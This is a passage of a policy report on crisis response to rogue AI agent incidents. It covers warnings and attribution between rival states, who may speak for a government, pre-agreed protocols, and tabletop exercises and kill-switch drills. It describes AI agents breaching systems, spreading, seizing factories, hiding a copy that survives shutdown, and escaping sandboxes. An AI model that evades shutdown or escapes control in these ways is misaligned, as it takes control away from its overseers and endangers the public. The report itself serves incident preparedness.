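A rival may not believe the warning either, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Suppose the victim's government initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It expects an innocent government to send a warning 80% of the time, and a guilty one to send a false warning 40% of the time. After receiving a warning, it should put the chance of a deliberate attack at:

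(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

The warning helps, but an 18% chance of a deliberate attack is still alarming. If the message includes evidence that a guilty state could produce only 5% of the time, such as full transcripts that match the victim's own logs, that chance falls below 3%. Checkable details therefore calm a rival more than assurances do, though they also reveal more.

On the same assumptions, silence would raise the chance of a deliberate attack to 56%, but only if an innocent government would know about the incident. In July, OpenAI took a week after the breach ended to realise that its agents were responsible, so Washington could not have warned anyone. A victim should therefore use the channel to ask whether the other country recognises the intrusion, and should not treat a slow reply as an admission.

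Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by separating notice from attribution. Like a company's first notice to a victim, a government's first message can be short and cover only what is known, without assigning blame.

Formal attribution can follow once several parties have checked the evidence. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends joint investigations and cites a case from December 2024, when Britain and the EU attributed a cyber threat to Russia. It also warns that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 caused political division and damaged the basis for a better response next time. Joint attribution by allies may not persuade a rival that distrusts all of them, so the rival's own experts need some way to examine the evidence.

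### Who may make the call

A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can normally speak for a country without special authorisation. A technical agency can pass on server addresses, but its assurance that no attack is under way means little unless it knows what its country's military and intelligence services are doing. An incident channel therefore needs engineers who can exchange evidence and an official who can speak for the leader. In Washington, Bessent, Clayton and the secretary of state could each claim to be that official, so the President should choose one in advance.

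A company can often warn the affected organisation faster than its government can. OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency about the Medicare breach, and US law does not appear to require a company to ask Washington before giving a foreign victim a factual warning. Export rules may restrict the technical details it can send. A company should also avoid anything that resembles a negotiation, because the Logan Act of 1799 forbids private Americans to deal with a foreign government to influence a dispute with the United States, though no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

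If the victim is in an allied country, the company can reasonably call the victim and the company's own government at the same time. Calling a rival state directly is riskier, because the recipient may take the call for an official message or a cover story. The company could send only the facts needed to block the agents and leave any statement about intent to its government. But officials may want to delay sending even those facts, for example to protect an intelligence operation. A rule could let the company send them if the government has not done so within, say, two hours.

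### Agreements ready before a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments should negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm conditions and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will. The core duties and wording should be fixed beforehand, with other parts modular so that governments can adapt them to the event. Existing institutions should be ready to enforce the agreement. Chatham House cites as an example the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, for which a full American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to agree.

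Kigali shows the value of an early draft, but governments dealing with industrial gases had months to negotiate. During an attack by fast agents they may have only hours, so the most useful document to prepare is probably much shorter than a treaty, such as an agreed form for the first warning. Chatham House also suggests tools that need no new treaty. For example, the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents, allied countries' AI safety institutes could form joint teams of technical experts, and governments could agree on "red lines" that would activate a protocol if crossed. Chatham House accepts that using any prepared agreement would still depend on political will at the time.

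The United States and China could agree on a simple timetable for the first 72 hours of an incident:

- **Within an hour:** whoever receives a warning or an inquiry acknowledges it, and both sides save their logs.
- **Within 24 hours:** the developer's government sends the known facts, says which systems it can't account for, and gives the victim a technical contact.
- **Within 72 hours:** the two sides compare their evidence and state what they agree on, what they dispute and what they still don't know.

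Each government could also promise not to accuse the other publicly during those three days unless the attack was killing people or disabling essential services. Both would keep the right to defend themselves, and the victim could disconnect its systems at any time. A guilty state could use the delay to hide evidence, so both sides would have to save their logs in the first hour. The victim couldn't check whether the other side had done this, but it could compare any records it later received with its own.

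## What exercises have tested

Companies and officials can rehearse their decisions before an attack, and the October guidance tells operators to run drills. The usual method is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator describes an imaginary incident in stages to the people who would handle a real one. After each stage, they explain what they would do and whom they would call, without touching any real systems.

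### What talking through an attack can reveal

Discussion exercises are an easy way to find gaps in coordination. If the facilitator asks who may take a model offline and two executives both claim the power, or nobody does, the company has learned that authority is unclear. If a player says she would phone the FBI, the facilitator can check whether she has the number. Discussion can also reveal conflicting aims, such as when the head of security wants to warn a victim at once and the lawyer wants to wait.

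A tabletop exercise can't show whether a shutdown works, because players only have to say that they have shut a model down. OpenAI blocked the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026, but found another version of the model still running nine days later. An exercise facilitator would probably have counted the shutdown as finished on the first day. Players are also more alert than on an ordinary shift, because they know the alarm in the scenario will turn out to be serious.

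People disagree about how much exercises show about leaders. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wants governments to fund more experimental wargames as evidence of how people behave under pressure. In the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, a participant was more doubtful, contrasting a scenario "designed more for practice" with the emotions of a real war. A game can reliably show that two ministers misunderstand each other's powers, but it is much weaker evidence that either would close a real data centre, because they lose no money or votes by closing an imaginary one.

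### CISA's exercises of 2024

CISA held the US government's first AI incident exercise with private companies in June 2024. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence took part.

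The aims were modest. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that one purpose was to agree on a vocabulary with companies new to the field and introduce them to CISA's established partners. Even the term "AI incident" could mean a threat to an AI system or to something an AI had built.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted a second exercise later that year. This time, companies that use AI in critical infrastructure joined the AI developers to test a draft of CISA's playbook for sharing information. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, and CISA credits them with shaping the version it published in January 2025. Its announcement doesn't identify any passage that changed because of the exercises. CISA has posted the first scenario on its page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*,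 but the page doesn't describe the mistakes participants made.

OpenAI's head of security praised the first exercise at the time. Two years later, agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services, and the company did not mention a report to CISA in its account of the incident. The staff on call that weekend may never have heard of the exercise, so companies need to rehearse with the people who work nights and weekends as well as with their managers.

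### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Each took two hours and needed no preparation. The players played members of the cabinet-level Principals Committee, and the facilitator played the national security adviser.

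In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players can consider military action against suspected states or a shutdown of digital systems. A week later in the game, they learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading around the world, seizing factories, and not communicating with anyone.

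The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

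Players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

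In every run, players questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and they didn't know which systems to disconnect first. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications everyone planned to use.

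Smith and colleagues draw three main lessons. The government needs to be able to analyse AI systems and attribute attacks quickly, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Critical infrastructure needs backups and secure communications. Officials also need a detailed plan, written beforehand, for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, more than a year before Trump and Xi agreed to create one for AI incidents.

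These results are suggestive, but the sample is small, and RAND adjusted the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues list 50 participant places across the four runs, 17 filled by current or former government officials and the rest by analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants for another scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series, about an AI-generated virus.

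The emphasis on attribution is partly a result of the script, which withholds the attacker's identity until the second turn. The players' uncertainty about what to disconnect is more informative, because officials would face that problem even if they knew who the attacker was.

"Robot Insurgency" also begins after the early decisions. People are already dead and the national leaders have already met, so the exercise doesn't test whether an engineer would stop the agents, whether a company would call the FBI, or how long the news would take to reach the White House. RAND plans to run the scenario again with faster attribution or ready-made playbooks, which could show whether the tools the players wanted would help.

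### Other exercises for officials

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its "Societal Warfare" scenario covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' fears about AI and jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. RAND warns that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. For example, the first official to reach a burning data centre would probably be a firefighter, who may not know which federal agency to call.

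The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that starts with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading laboratory, then adds signs of foreign interference. This reverses the order in "Robot Insurgency", where players may suspect a state before they learn that the agents acted alone. Officials who practise both may be slower to settle on the first explanation.

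Members and staff of two US House committees also took part in a simulated Taiwan crisis set in 2027, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. In the scenario, suspected Chinese attackers used AI against ports, freight railways and airports, and the players had to decide which networks to defend first. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted in spring 2025. That exercise explored possible futures and did not rehearse a response.

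The most useful results for deciding when to involve national leaders come from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, so the government could no longer limit the harm by pressuring one developer.

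The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also could not independently test FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Officials in Trump's Super Intelligence Force could face a similar conflict.

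### What laboratories have rehearsed

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes AI company executives planning for a public revolt after a major AI-related cyberattack. They are focusing mainly on educating Congress so that their companies can influence the laws that follow. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, but did not give their results. Anthropic declined to comment.

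In a live drill, staff have to stop something that is really running, which a discussion can't test. OpenAI's replay of the July attack and Anthropic's supervised escape tests are close to live drills, but the replay tested alarms and the escape tests look for weaknesses in the sandbox. Neither shows how quickly staff could stop hundreds of cooperating agents. Homeland Security News Wire, which proposed the stand-down drill, argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until the agents pass it.

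There is some reason to doubt that untested kill switches will work. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent, though the article doesn't name the company or explain the failure.

A drill also has to check what happens outside the agent. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make, so testers need to check that system too. The article also reports August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut agents' network access and their links to the machines running the models.

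One successful drill proves little. If a shutdown fails with probability f, and the drills are independent, the chance that it works in all of n drills is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

A switch that fails one time in four would still pass four drills in a row about 32% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time, a company needs 59 successes in a row. It could run that many automated drills on a test cluster in a few days, but it could never gather its executives that often. The technical stop therefore needs frequent drills, separate from exercises for the people who decide.

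### An exercise for all three decisions

An exercise that combined discussion with a live drill could test the lockdown, the notice to authorities and the route to national leaders together. The company would run harmless practice agents on an isolated copy of its systems, and its staff would have to stop them with the real controls. Officials would respond to an imaginary victim but make real phone calls.

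The participants should sit in separate rooms, because people at one table learn things they would not know in an emergency. One room should hold the company's on-call engineer, the researcher in charge of the test, a lawyer and an executive. A second holds the victim's security team. A third holds duty officers from the cyber agency, the police and the intelligence service, and an official from the White House coordination groups or their local equivalent. The minister, or whoever would take the minister's calls in an emergency, stays at work and waits for a call.

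| Hour | New information | Who receives it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | An evaluation is producing unusual network traffic | On-call engineer | Whether she pauses it |
| 0:20 | The researcher says the traffic is part of the test | On-call engineer | Whether she gives way |
| 1:00 | A monitor stops reporting, and the executive can't be reached | Company | Who widens the lockdown |
| 2:00 | A foreign hospital finds an intruder in its network | Victim | Whom it calls |
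| 3:00 | The hospital's address appears in the company's logs | Company | Whether it warns the hospital and the authorities |
| 4:00 | A weak intelligence report points to a hostile state | Agencies | Whether they brief the minister, and how they describe the doubt |
| 6:00 | The hospital cancels operations and a reporter calls | Everyone | What the minister says to the public and the other government |
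| 8:00 | The company's dashboard shows no agents running, but one hidden copy remains | Company | Whether anyone checks before approving a restart |

Observers would time each decision from the moment someone had enough information to make it. They could compare those times with some from the 2026 record and with OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking a severe alert.

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Comparison |
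|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | First serious alert | The last agent's last action, including on connected services | More than five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July |
| Time to notify the victim | The company has evidence of an outside victim | A named person at the victim acknowledges the warning | 29 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, then almost 36 hours unread |
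| Time to notify the authorities | The same evidence | A duty officer acknowledges the report | Unknown for OpenAI's role in the July breach |
| Time to reach a minister | An agency receives the report | The minister can repeat the main facts and the main doubts | Unknown for the July breach |

Scoring teams on speed alone would reward a team that stopped everything and called everyone. The organisers should therefore run the exercise more than once, use a harmless alarm in some runs, and not tell the players which runs those are. They can then count unnecessary stops and calls as well as slow ones. They should also check whether each message separated known facts from guesses.

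The best material for exercises would come from real incidents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that 31 members of Congress asked OpenAI for internal logs from July, and that Representative Greg Casar, who led the request, criticised the company for not handing them over. If sensitive details were removed, responders at other companies could use such logs to practise with the same confusing evidence that OpenAI's staff had.

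Every call and message in the exercise should begin with the word "exercise", and organisers should give advance warning to any foreign government involved, so that nobody mistakes the exercise for an attack.
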